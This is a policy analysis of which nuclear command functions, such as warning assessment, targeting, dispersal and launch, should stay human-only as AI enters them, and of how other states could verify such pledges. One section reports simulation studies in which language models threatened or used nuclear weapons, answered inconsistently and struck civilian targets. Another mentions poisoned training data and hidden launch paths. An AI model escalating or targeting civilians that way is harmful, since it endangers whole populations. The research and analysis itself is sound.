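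| Human confirmation | Keeps all the benefits of AI | The officer may have nothing to check the verdict against | About one minute |
| Human verdict from an independent source | An AI error cannot pass unchecked | Needs a separate feed and people who can read it | None of the eight minutes if the source is a satellite; one to six if it is a radar |

In 1979, officers with direct data saw anomalies within one minute, and the whole conference took less than six. If the independent source is a satellite, officers can finish such a check well before the radars report, without using any of the final eight minutes. If it is a radar, the check has to fit into those minutes. A six-minute check would leave the President two minutes, which is too few, while a one-minute check would leave seven. The check would probably add closer to one minute than six, since a conference has to take place under any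 of the rules.

Missiles from nearby submarines leave far less time. Forden and colleagues calculated in 2000 that Tridents launched from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radars first detected them. A six-minute check would take most of that time. But launch on warning might not be feasible in such an attack, with or without a human-only rule. If Russian missiles need the same seven minutes as American ones to get clear, even an immediate assessment would leave Russia's leaders only about three minutes to decide.

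These costs come as much from a launch-on-warning posture as from the human check. Podvig observed that launching on warning requires assessment to be "almost automatic", with little or no time to recognize an error. A state that plans to retaliate only after an attack can give people longer to assess a warning without losing anything it needs. Delay can also be useful, and a panellist at the Federation's 2026 workshop argued that slow human channels help to calm a crisis.

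Of the three rules, requiring a human verdict from an independent source best protects warning assessment. It allows AI to filter, compare and raise doubts, while keeping the arrangement that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. Even the old satellites discarded almost all their data before anyone saw it, so the rule should define "no AI" to mean that no machine-learning system has processed the feed, and should allow fixed filters. Where possible, the independent source should also use different physics from the sensor that raised the alarm, because an officer who checked the 1983 satellite images against the same satellite's raw data would still have seen bright spots over Montana.

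Some states could not adopt the rule immediately. In 2000 Russia's satellites could watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day, which left its officers without satellite data to compare with radar data for at least seven. A state with only one kind of sensor would have to build a second kind or accept that its warnings are weak evidence. It would also have to keep training people to read the direct feed, even if the AI were right every day for years.

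Attack characterization needs a looser rule. No officer can compute the paths of 2,000 missiles by hand, and the estimate changes with every new track. Software can do that work, but a human should confirm who is attacking and on roughly what scale before the summary reaches the leader, because those two facts shape the choice of response. The independent feed can also help here by showing whether there are five missiles, two thousand or none, though it may not give an exact count. Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the officers who judge whether an attack is under way should not be the ones responsible for responding to it. A state could apply the same separation to its software.

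## Should target selection and retargeting be human-only?

Each option on the President's prepared list is a set of targets, and nobody could examine every target in a few minutes. Whoever writes the list therefore decides much of what the President can order. If software writes it, a human could authorize a launch against targets that a machine chose, and a pledge to keep only the launch decision human would allow this.

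### How targets get into a plan

The President sets the objectives for American nuclear planning in written guidance, and the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs add detail. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Strategic Command and the regional commands then nominate, vet and select targets. Engineers working with the Defense Intelligence Agency model how well each target would withstand a nuclear explosion and express the result as a "vulnerability number".

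Planners next choose a weapon and an aim point, known as the "desired ground zero". One weapon may damage several targets, so the aim point need not be the centre of any of them. Planners also estimate the harm to civilians, which they can reduce by using a smaller weapon, exploding it higher to limit fallout, or moving the aim point. Finally, they fit the strikes to the available forces, allowing for how long each weapon takes to prepare and deliver.

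Lawyers also review the targets. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) collects ten documents released by Strategic Command. A memorandum from the late 1990s requires legal review of all operational plans and preplanned targets, with "no exceptions for nuclear weapons". The lawyers ask whether an object contributes effectively to enemy military action and whether destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If they doubt that it has a military purpose, they must treat it as civilian. Places such as hospitals and religious sites normally go on a no-strike list.

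The lawyers also advise on whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, which a 2018 briefing calls a "highly open-ended" judgement. Software could estimate the number of deaths, but how many are too many is a moral question. The documents set out the rules but not how often targets have been removed because a lawyer objected.

After the Cold War, the number of targets in the main US war plan fell from 10,000 to around 2,000 (Kristensen 1998, *Nuclear Futures*). Political leaders still see little of the plan's detail. *Obama and the Nuclear War Plan* (Kristensen 2010) describes it as the military's interpretation of the President's guidance. According to *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies May 2001* (Nautilus Institute 2001), very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the plan, and even fewer understood how guidance became targets.

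Long before AI, presidents depended on menus of strike options that other people wrote, and a ban on AI would not change that. But when a human planner selects a target, the President's staff can ask why it is on the list, and a named officer can answer for it. A machine learning model may not produce a reason that anyone can check.

### What computers already do when targets change

Retargeting involves two jobs. Planners work out a new strike, and crews load it into the weapons. Computers have sped up both.

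In the 1990s, Strategic Command developed adaptive planning to plan strikes against "rogue" states quickly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *White House Guidance Led to New Nuclear Strike Plans Against Proliferators*. The Federation's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* describes a $650 million upgrade to Minuteman launch centres, after which retargeting tasks that had taken 30 or 40 minutes took only a few. Air Force Global Strike Command has a mandatory instruction for the missiles' targeting software, under the Air Force's rules on nuclear safety and certification.

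As with warning systems, a declaration on targeting has to define AI, or it could rule out software that missile crews have used for decades.

The declaration also has to name the act it covers, as an earlier pledge shows. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop storing target data in the guidance systems of their strategic missiles. An American ambassador could then tell reporters that US strategic forces targeted no country. But the war plans still existed, and Kristensen points out that crews could reload the data within minutes.

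### Kimball's ban and Ford's decision aid

Kimball wants AI kept out of targeting, both in war plans and during a nuclear war, because he fears that leaders with little time could receive a list of countermoves devised by algorithms. AI systems can also produce results that nobody programmed or predicted, which he considers intolerable in nuclear operations. And he argues that faster planning may weaken human oversight of both the plans and the final decision.

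Ford's impression is that a President now has a short menu of options, and that nobody could add much to it in a few minutes. He therefore compares AI with this situation rather than with ideal advice. A large team of experienced advisers with hours to work might do better than software, but a President under attack would not have that team or those hours. A well-designed AI tool could build an option around the President's wishes and estimate its military effect and the harm to civilians. Ford accepts the danger of automation bias, but he believes such a tool could allow more human moral judgement than the present system does.

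### Ten minutes to spare a city

Suppose a President has ten minutes to respond to an attack. The most suitable strike option includes a command bunker on the edge of a city of a million people, and the President wants to retaliate but spare the city.

Under Kimball's ban, the outcome depends on what planners did beforehand. They could group an option's aim points by city and let the President leave out any group. This would require only a table, not AI, and lawyers could review it in peacetime. Planners could not write out a separate version of the option for every combination of cities a President might want to spare, since ten cities would require 1,024 versions.

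If planners had not done this, officers would have to cross out aim points by hand. They might miss one outside the city whose fallout would drift over it, or forget that the weapon aimed at the bunker was also supposed to destroy a nearby airfield.

With Ford's tool, the President could ask in plain words for an option that spares the city. The tool would find every aim point that endangers it and look for alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planned weapon has an 80% chance of arriving and a 90% chance of doing enough damage if it arrives:

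| Choice for the bunker | Chance of enough damage |
|---|---|
| The planned weapon | 72% |
| One smaller weapon that does enough damage 60% of the time it arrives | 48% |
| Two such smaller weapons, if they succeed or fail independently | 73% |
| No weapon | 0% |

The President could see these choices beside an estimate of the deaths from each, which would improve on a fixed package. But ordinary software can calculate those estimates. Machine learning would help mainly by interpreting the request and searching many combinations, and it could introduce errors. For example, the tool might take "the city" to mean the centre without the suburbs, and the President would see only the finished option.

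Retargeting missiles also takes time. If the President needs one minute to explain the request, the tool one minute to answer it, officers two minutes to check the answer and crews three minutes to load the new targets, three of the ten minutes remain for the decision. Leaving out a group of targets is quicker because no one has to load new data. The missiles aimed at the bunker, for example, would stay in their silos.

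Kimball proposes easing the time pressure by moving away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. A President who can wait several hours can ask human planners for a new option. Even a President who fires the land-based missiles immediately could hold back the submarine-launched missiles while planners rework the rest of the strike.

Ford is right that a President may need more than a few fixed strike packages, but Kimball's worry about who composes the new ones is also justified. A rule that lets software remove approved targets during a crisis, but not add new ones, would address much of both concerns. A target added by software would skip the vetting and legal review that the others have passed. Removing a target cannot put an unreviewed place under attack, but it may weaken the strike, and the President should be told this.

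Even a tool limited in this way could make a launch more likely. A President who sees an estimate of 3,000 deaths instead of 300,000 may be more willing to give the order. The estimate depends on wind, population data and where the weapons land, so it could be badly wrong.

The choice of what to spare should also stay with people. Sparing a capital might signal a wish to negotiate, or keep alive the leaders who could stop the war. Ford's doubt that machines can manage escalation suggests that a tool may calculate the consequences of sparing a city but should not recommend which one to spare.

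### Human review in conventional war

Some evidence on how people review machine-made targets comes from recent conventional wars, and much of it is contested. Ford relays press reports that Lavender, an Israeli program, helped the army list 37,000 people to target in Gaza, based on their ties to Hamas. Under pressure to produce more targets, some operators reportedly acted as a "rubber stamp". Ford also cites reports about Project Maven, an American program that identifies targets. One account described operators agreeing in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept", and an operator could reportedly approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

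Ford says that he cannot judge these concerns from outside, and that the operators may have become much better at their work. At 80 targets an hour, an operator spends 45 seconds on each, compared with two minutes at the slower rate. That could be careless, or the proposals could be so good that 45 seconds is enough. Finding out would require a count of the errors that operators let through, which none of these figures measures.

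The United States has since used AI to speed up targeting in its 2026 war with Iran, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). AI Frontiers reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about 15 an hour. *What is Human in Judgment?* also describes an experiment in which West Point cadets and members of the public had to identify a military target with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The experiment found some evidence that the cadets understood AI's benefits and risks better than similar civilians did. This is mildly encouraging about military training, but a theoretical exercise cannot reproduce the pressure of a nuclear attack.

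Peacetime nuclear planning doesn't need to be this rushed. Eight officers could review 2,000 targets in about a year, spending a full working day on each. In a crisis, review could be far more rushed than anything reported about Maven. If officers had two minutes to check a new option with 100 aim points, they would have just over a second for each. If they only had to check five changes to an option that lawyers had already reviewed, they would have 24 seconds for each change. A state that allows software to adapt options should therefore require the software to start from a reviewed option and display every change.

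AI Frontiers argues that armed forces have little use for AI against large, pre-chosen nuclear targets, which is persuasive for missile silos and bomber bases. But mobile missile launchers are harder to find, so AI would be most useful for retargeting against them during a war, when people have the least time to check its work.

### How language models behave in nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, respond to simulated nuclear crises. Two studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), seem to reach opposite results.

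| | Jensen and colleagues, August 2026 | Payne, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 |
| Task | Advise a real nuclear-armed state by choosing one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use | Lead one of two fictional nuclear-armed states through a crisis |
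| Scenarios | 76 on escalation, and 75 on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons | Seven kinds of crisis, played in 21 games |
| Nuclear threats | 8% to 22% of escalation answers, depending on the model | Nuclear signalling in every game |
| Nuclear use | Under 2% of escalation answers for every model | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games |

Payne's paper reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. King's College London's summary of the study, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes the 95% as threats of nuclear strikes.

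Part of the gap between the studies arises because one counts answers and the other counts whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players deciding each turn. If each of those 31 or so decisions carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in just under half of the games. The rest must come from other differences, such as the models, the scenarios and Payne's games having winners and losers.

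Deadlines seem to have made nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

One of his games resembles the case of the spared city. GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes, "explicitly avoiding population centers". But the game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to simulate accidents and misunderstandings, and it changed this order to all-out nuclear war. In another game, by contrast, Gemini threatened to destroy its opponent's population centres.

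Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the answers in a different order each time. All five responses agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model's answers included a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. The advice also depended on which state the model was advising. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 31% of the answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may reflect real differences in strategy.

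These studies are weak evidence about a purpose-built planning tool. Neither measured whether a model could identify a target correctly, choose a suitable yield or estimate civilian deaths. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show that the models are more warlike than officials. The researchers expect that systems with their own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently. Developers have since released newer models.

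The inconsistency is still a reason for caution about any tool built on a language model, because two officers who asked it to spare the same city might receive different target lists. Some of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A planning tool could use a lower temperature, but it might then give the same wrong answer every time. The effect of deadlines also matters, because adaptive targeting would be done under time pressure.

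A study of conventional war comes closer to target selection. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated conflicts run with three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three attacked civilian targets, with averages ranging from 0.90 times per simulation for Gemini to 3.47 for Llama. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the conflicts went on, and the study's casualty measure rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. These were off-the-shelf models, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

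Drinkall also describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon prototype that uses language models to draft operations plans and orders. The Pentagon is starting with the commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific and plans to extend it to all combatant commands, including Strategic Command. The programme's description doesn't mention nuclear plans, but the people who write those plans could end up with a general planning tool without any government having decided to use AI for nuclear targeting.

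A better test of a nuclear planning tool would include planted errors, such as a school marked as a barracks, and count how many the reviewing officers catch. It would also repeat each request and compare the target lists.

### Four acts to name in a declaration

"Target selection" and "retargeting" cover several kinds of work, so a declaration would be clearer if it named four acts and gave a rule for each.

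| Act | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Proposing targets | AI may propose, but a human planner must examine the evidence and make the nomination |
| Approving targets | Human-only, after legal review and before the target enters any plan or option |
| Assigning weapons | Software may calculate, but a human must approve the weapon, the aim point and the expected civilian harm |
| Changing aim after launch authorization | Human-only, with a new order from the leader for any new target |

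Kimball's ban could also stop AI from proposing targets, depending on how a state interpreted "selection". In peacetime a state would lose little by accepting this broader ban, since its planners have time to work without AI. But it would give up software that might detect a new hospital beside an old target. Letting AI propose targets keeps this benefit, provided that planners do not treat its proposals as partly approved. A state could guard against that by requiring planners to record their own reasons for each nomination.

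Target approval is the most important act to reserve for humans, because whoever approves a target decides that a place may be destroyed and that the expected deaths are acceptable. Reserving it would also require a state to change almost nothing, because American rules already require people to approve targets. A crisis exception would defeat the purpose, since new targets are most likely to appear in a crisis.

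Assigning weapons to targets affects how many people die. A weapon with a larger yield could destroy the bunker in the example more reliably, but it could also destroy the city. If a missile failed, software might replace it with one that carries a larger warhead. A human could approve such substitutions in advance, within limits on yield and civilian harm, so that the software would not need approval each time.

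Of the targeting functions, changing targets after the President has chosen an option most directly affects the launch decision. If software can do this, the President has not really authorized the strike that follows. A pledge covering only "the decision to use nuclear weapons" would still permit it.

The rule has to distinguish steering a weapon from choosing its target. AI Frontiers describes new hypersonic glide weapons that use AI-enabled controls to adjust their course within microseconds. No human could approve each adjustment, and none needs to if the weapon is still flying to the place the leader authorized.

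Updating the aim at a moving target is harder to classify. Suppose the President authorizes a strike on a mobile launcher in a forest, and the launcher drives into a town before the weapon is released. The strike would now kill far more people. The leader's order should therefore name the target and set an area and a limit on civilian harm. Software could update the aim within those limits, but any change outside them would need a new human decision.

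## Should force dispersal be human-only?

States disperse nuclear forces to make them harder for an enemy to target. Bombers fly to other airfields or wait in the air, mobile missiles leave their garrisons on trucks or trains, and submarines put to sea. Dispersal doesn't involve firing a weapon, and the forces can return. Hardly any official text or published proposal on human control deals with dispersal, so the case for a human-only rule rests mostly on inference from past nuclear alerts.

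### How dispersal protects a force

Hobson (1991), in *The ICBM Basing Question*, measured the protection as a "price to attack", the number of warheads an attacker must use for each warhead it destroys. A value below 1 rewards striking first, because the attacker destroys more warheads than it uses. The table gives his estimates for forces of 500 warheads.

| Time on the move before the attack arrives | Trains with ten-warhead missiles | Soviet SS-25 missiles on trucks |
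|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 15 minutes | No estimate | 0.4 |
| 30 minutes | No estimate | 1.5 |
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 hours | 2.9 | No estimate |
| 24 hours | 40 | No estimate |

Both forces are among the easiest nuclear targets to destroy while they are in garrison. After a day on the railways, the trains are almost impossible to attack if the enemy cannot locate individual trains.

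Bombers depend on warning in the same way. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock from 1961 so that an attack could not destroy them on the ground. It stopped in 1968 after several accidents. In the last, a bomber crashed at Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in its four nuclear bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. Although a state can reverse a dispersal, an accident during it may cause irreversible harm.

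American procedures have long treated dispersal and launch as different acts. According to a history by Strategic Air Command (1974), a general was always airborne in case an attack destroyed the command's headquarters. The general was supposed to first take the emergency actions needed for the force to survive, and then, "if necessary", carry out orders to attack.

### Why other states react

An adversary can see many of these movements, and governments have often wanted it to. U.S. Air Force doctrine lists "alert posturing" among the ways bombers can send a signal in a crisis. During the Suez crisis of 1956, according to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, bomber crews took off so that Soviet radar would detect them. Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* recounts how President Richard Nixon ordered an alert in October 1969 to show Moscow and Hanoi how far he would go to end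 the Vietnam War. The National Security Archive's *Movement and Madman* (2023) lists movements of bombers and missile submarines among the alert's operations.

Dispersal can work as a signal. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, Paul Bracken describes how two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the US East Coast in April 1978. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and then dispersed the aircraft, to "let the Soviets know that we know". The submarines soon moved back out.

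Bracken thinks dispersing forces in a crisis could be dangerous because it might look like preparation for an attack. One side disperses as a precaution. The other side detects this within minutes through satellites and radio intercepts, and its commanders take their own precautions, which the first side then detects. Each step is defensive, but together they move both forces closer to war, a process Bracken compares to the mobilizations of 1914. Around the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet and American forces were on alert for virtually the same 30 days, according to Barrett's list of known alerts. Scott Sagan found that American personnel made mistakes during the crisis that could plausibly have convinced leaders on one side that the other had attacked.

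### The alert of October 1973

On the night of 24 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Nixon that the Soviet Union might act alone to enforce a ceasefire. While Nixon slept, his advisers met and put US forces worldwide on DEFCON 3, the middle level of a five-step readiness scale.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives a different trigger, a mistaken intelligence report that the Soviet Union had sent nuclear-armed Scud missiles to Egypt. But Strategic Air Command's *Chronology Middle East Crisis* (1973), compiled that December, supports the letter as the trigger. In it, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs describes the Soviet message and says the US response included a "signal of elevation in force readiness".

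The command began sending advance teams to dispersal bases, then stopped them about 21 hours into the alert. It also flew 71 B-52 bombers home from Guam, the first about twelve hours after the order. At a base in Michigan, workmen repairing a klaxon at the softball field accidentally set off the one in the bomber crews' building. The crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the command post called them back.

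The Politburo met in Moscow about five hours after the decision in Washington. A Soviet Foreign Ministry official who attended described the meeting twenty years later in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. Some members wanted to respond with a Soviet alert. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said, "We should have responded to mobilization with mobilization." Then Brezhnev asked whether they could simply not respond, since Nixon was "too nervous" and needed to cool down. Most of his colleagues welcomed the idea.

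If Soviet forces had been set to disperse automatically when the United States raised its alert level, Brezhnev could not have made that choice. This is an inference from one participant's memory, and the Soviet leaders had other reasons for restraint. Their army was not ready to fight, and Brezhnev was about to address an international peace congress. But a program triggered by American alerts would not take such reasons into account.

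The episode reflects poorly on human judgement in general. According to the same official, Moscow had never approved the intervention that the alert was meant to prevent. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008), a study in the Pentagon's reading room, calls the American signalling "useless and irrelevant". It is equally critical of an Israeli nuclear alert a few days earlier. It describes that alert as a reaction to the Scuds and says that only chance prevented a confrontation with Moscow.

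### The case for automatic dispersal

Supporters of automation can point first to speed. Hobson estimated that an SS-25 needed about five minutes to get moving and ten minutes of driving to escape a single warhead aimed at its garrison. Suppose enemy missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and a satellite detects them immediately. The price to attack rises roughly with the square of the driving time, because the area in which a truck could be hiding grows that way. Scaling his figures gives these rough results:

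| Who gives the order, and when | Driving time | Price to attack |
|---|---|---|
| A machine, immediately | 25 minutes | 1.0 |
| A duty officer, after one minute | 24 minutes | 1.0 |
| A conference, after five minutes | 20 minutes | 0.7 |
| Anyone, after radar confirmation at 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.2 |

Taking one minute for human judgement reduces the protection from dispersal by almost nothing, while taking five minutes reduces it by about a third. Waiting for radar would remove nearly all of it, so the order has to rest on satellite data alone. Automation might not help at all against missiles from a nearby submarine. Hobson put their flight time to the central United States at 10 to 15 minutes, and a force as slow to escape as the SS-25 would be lost even if a machine ordered dispersal at once.

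People may also be unavailable when needed. In 1973, Strategic Air Command had too few generals to fill the posts its emergency plan required. Its head of operations concluded that the shortage at one base "would have inhibited" dispersing the airborne command posts and sending up bombers under orders to turn back unless told to attack. The command solved the problem within two months by assigning the duty to six named positions, a much smaller change than automating it.

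AI gives states a newer reason to automate dispersal. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argues that sensors everywhere and the analysis of very large data sets may let an adversary reliably detect even moving missiles and submarines. By Hobson's figures, if an attacker could find individual trains, the number of warheads it would need for each warhead destroyed in a fully dispersed rail force would fall from 40 to about 0.1. Shanahan warns that a state that loses confidence in its ability to retaliate has more reason to strike first.

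*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that states could respond by moving their forces more, building more silos or adopting launch on warning. It cites a report from a US weapons laboratory that proposes road-mobile missiles as a backup in case submarines become easier to find. It also cites Chinese researchers who say that China and Russia fear better tracking of mobile launchers. If both concerns are justified, the same technology could expose both submarines and road-mobile missiles.

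A launcher that an enemy is tracking would have to keep moving. At 45 kilometres an hour, the speed Hobson assumed for an American design, half an hour after being sighted it could be anywhere within about 22 kilometres of that spot, an area of about 1,600 square kilometres. A force of 100 launchers that each moved every half hour would need 4,800 decisions a day about where to go next. No headquarters could review them all, so software would have to make most of them. This is a reason to automate the routes of a force that has already dispersed, but it does not show that a machine should decide when the force leaves its base.

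### What an automatic order would do after a false alarm

The false alarm of June 1980 shows the danger of automatic dispersal. About a hundred B-52s prepared for take-off, and Bracken writes that nearly all of them would have flown to positions over the Arctic if the error had lasted a little longer. Bombers that took off automatically would have been in the air before officers had compared the sensor data, and Soviet commanders would have seen a real movement of nuclear forces with no explanation for it.

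Such mistakes could be common. The sensor in the earlier worked example would trigger about ten mistaken dispersals for every correct one. An adversary might learn to ignore the mistaken ones in a calm year but might not ignore them in a crisis. In *False Alarms and Incidents*, Podvig (2025) considers false alarms much more dangerous during a crisis.

If both sides automated dispersal, a false alarm could trigger events that seemed to confirm it. A fault in the first state's system would send its forces out of their bases, the second state's system would detect this and disperse its own forces, and the first state's system would then detect real enemy activity. No government has publicly described such a system, so the danger is hypothetical, but it is still a good reason for a state not to automate its own dispersal.

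A state can also protect its mobile forces with less reliance on speed by keeping some of them away from their bases at all times, as it does with submarines on patrol. These forces need no warning, and an adversary learns little from their routine movements. The drawbacks are cost, wear, the risk of accidents and public opposition, which Hobson gives as the reason the United States preferred garrisons to trains moving at random. In *Reykjavik Revisited*, Blair suggested reducing the threat instead. He argued that if the United States took its forces off high alert, Russia, whose forces were vulnerable to surprise attack, would have less reason to keep its missiles ready to fire.

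### The order, the routes and the weapons

Some official promises of human control, such as Britain's and India's, are broad enough to include dispersal, but none mentions it by name. Shanahan comes closest to proposing human control of dispersal when he urges leaders to affirm it over all aspects of nuclear "deployment and employment", since US doctrine places deployment under force management. He does not discuss dispersal separately, so the rule suggested here is an inference from the evidence on alerts. It divides dispersal into three decisions, and a state could reserve two for humans and leave one largely to software.

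The order to disperse should be human-only, because an adversary may take dispersal for preparation to attack. It does not have to come from the head of state. A duty officer could give it within a minute, on weaker evidence than a launch would require, since a mistaken dispersal can usually be undone. Delegating this order is far less dangerous than delegating the authority to launch. Software could wake the crews and start the engines, as long as nothing left the base without the officer's decision. The officer must be free to refuse, because an officer who had to order dispersal whenever a warning light came on would add no human judgment. Blair has described American and Russian launch procedures as "going to war by checklist", in Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007).

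Software can choose the routes and hiding places within an area that people have approved. The limits matter because location can be a signal. In 1978, Soviet submarines alarmed Washington simply by moving closer to the United States. The area people approve should also exclude towns. The software would need to choose unpredictably, or an enemy with a copy of it could work out where the missiles were going. Because the software would hold the position of every launcher, it would also be a prime target for spies.

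Any release of warheads or launch codes should require a separate human decision, at a higher level than the order to move. Some states may store warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, and sending both out together removes a barrier to launch that would take time to restore. It also exposes the warheads to accidents like the one at Thule. The same rule would cover codes, such as the partial unlocking codes that the Soviet General Staff was to send to the Perimeter system in a crisis. If a missile already carries its warhead, the order to leave the garrison also releases the warhead, and a duty officer may be too junior to give it. India may be moving toward keeping warheads on its missiles, since Su and colleagues report that its sealed Agni missile canisters allow warheads to be fitted in advance.

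## How could other states tell that a function is still in human hands?

A satellite can photograph a mobile missile leaving its garrison, but it cannot show whether an officer or a program gave the order. In 1984, American intelligence tracked the Soviet exercise of Perimeter but could not see whether a person had triggered it. A government has the same difficulty when checking a rival's declaration of human control. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have "no means of verification" of human control over each other's weapons.

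### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Arms control treaties have mostly limited large objects that take a long time to build. Satellites can detect silo digging, submarine construction and missile tests, but they can't detect launch software. Two launch centres could look identical, even from the inside, when only one of them needs its crew to turn their keys before a launch.

Software can also change overnight. The 2011 US instruction on regional missile warning let a site commander reduce the operator's two actions to one in a crisis. Someone who inspected the site the day before such a change would have reported a stricter rule than the one in force. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that people overstate the pace of change as an obstacle, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. That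 is a good answer to the worry that an agreement will be out of date within months, but it doesn't address settings that can be changed the night after an inspection.

Nuclear-armed states would also be reluctant to admit inspectors, because a rival can learn far more from reading code than from counting warheads. An inspector who reads warning software learns which signals it discards, and so how an attack might evade it. The Federation's memo lists poisoned training data and tampered code among the ways to attack AI in a command system, and both are easier for someone who knows the system.

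A command system also has many parts. Suppose one of 200 components contained a hidden way to launch without a human, and inspectors examined a random 20 each year. They would have a 10% chance each year of examining that component, and they would still have to recognize the hidden launch path. States also could not simply add software to an existing inspection scheme, because New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

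### Would intrusive inspection be enough?

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Texas National Security Review, 2025) that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". He notes that AI development is mostly civilian and happens indoors, where satellites can't see it, so inspectors would have to go inside. Even there, he argues, they could not tell what a computer was doing without viewing the code actually running on it, and a determined state could easily disguise that code's purpose. States would also have to give up useful capabilities in return for a promise they could not check, so Lin would rather see each state restrain itself.

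The opacity of machine learning, which Lin also discusses, strengthens the argument. An inspector with full access to a conventional program could at least try to trace its instructions, but full access to a trained model might not reveal when it would report an attack.

One possible check is a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from a program's code. If inspectors recorded the fingerprint on one visit and found the same one on the next, they would know that the program had not changed, without reading it. But the fingerprint would not show what the program did. A rigged computer could also display the approved program's fingerprint while running a different program.

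Lin's argument is about limits on AI, so it applies most directly to an AI-free rule. To verify that rule, inspectors would have to show that no relevant computer contains AI. A human-only rule requires a human decision, whose presence is easier to demonstrate. But it is hard to show that the function cannot be carried out without that decision. Observers could watch two officers turn their keys and never learn of a second circuit that would fire the missiles without them.

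How much this matters varies by function:

| Function | What outsiders might see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Warning assessment | Officers conferring about an alarm | Whether AI had already merged or filtered what they saw |
| Attack characterization | An officer naming the attacker and the scale | How software arrived at the count |
| Target selection | Almost nothing | Who or what put a place on the list |
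| Retargeting | A crew loading new target data in a demonstration | Who chose the target, and whether anyone could load it remotely |
| Force dispersal | Forces leaving, and how soon after an alarm | Who gave the order |
| Launch authorization | Crews on duty, and the steps they take in a drill | A second path to launch that bypasses them |

Lin is most clearly right about target selection. Planners work on target lists in offices for years, and the lists are so secret that no state would show them to a rival to prove that a person had written them. Retargeting is nearly as hard to check. States have made promises about it anyway, such as the 1994 agreement to remove target data from missiles, even though crews could restore the data within minutes.

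His argument is weaker for launch authorization. A state that replaced the ten officers of a missile squadron with software would probably have to rebuild the launch centres, close training courses and reassign staff, and other states might learn of some of these changes. But a state that kept its crews and secretly added a way to bypass them would leave much less evidence.

A rival can study how a state disperses its forces over time. If bombers took off within seconds of every alarm, the rival would have good reason to suspect a machine. A slower response would not prove that a human made the decision, since a programmer can tell a machine to wait a minute. Outside observation may therefore catch a careless violator, but it cannot confirm that an honest state is complying.

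Public announcements and contracts sometimes reveal work on warning software. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Other governments can use this announcement to learn where AI is likely to enter American warning systems, without inspecting them. AI Frontiers cited similar evidence from the Chinese military's requests for proposals. The absence of a public contract is weak evidence that a function is still in human hands, because the most sensitive work is the least likely to be made public.

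### What a state could offer instead

No agreed text yet exists for inspectors to enforce. Perry World House notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have made no formal commitments to renounce them. A state can support its declaration in several other ways. None would prove that the declaration is true, but some would make a false one harder to sustain.

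| Measure | Functions it suits best | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | All six | The rule, but not whether anyone follows it |
| Domestic law | Launch authorization, approval of targets | The legal duty and who bears it |
| Description of the human act | Launch authorization, warning assessment, dispersal | The steps an enemy might try to block or imitate |
| Reports to other states | Warning assessment, attack characterization, targeting | Which jobs AI does, and so where an attacker might interfere |
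| Exercises with observers | Warning assessment, launch authorization, dispersal | Procedures, and possibly timings and weak points |
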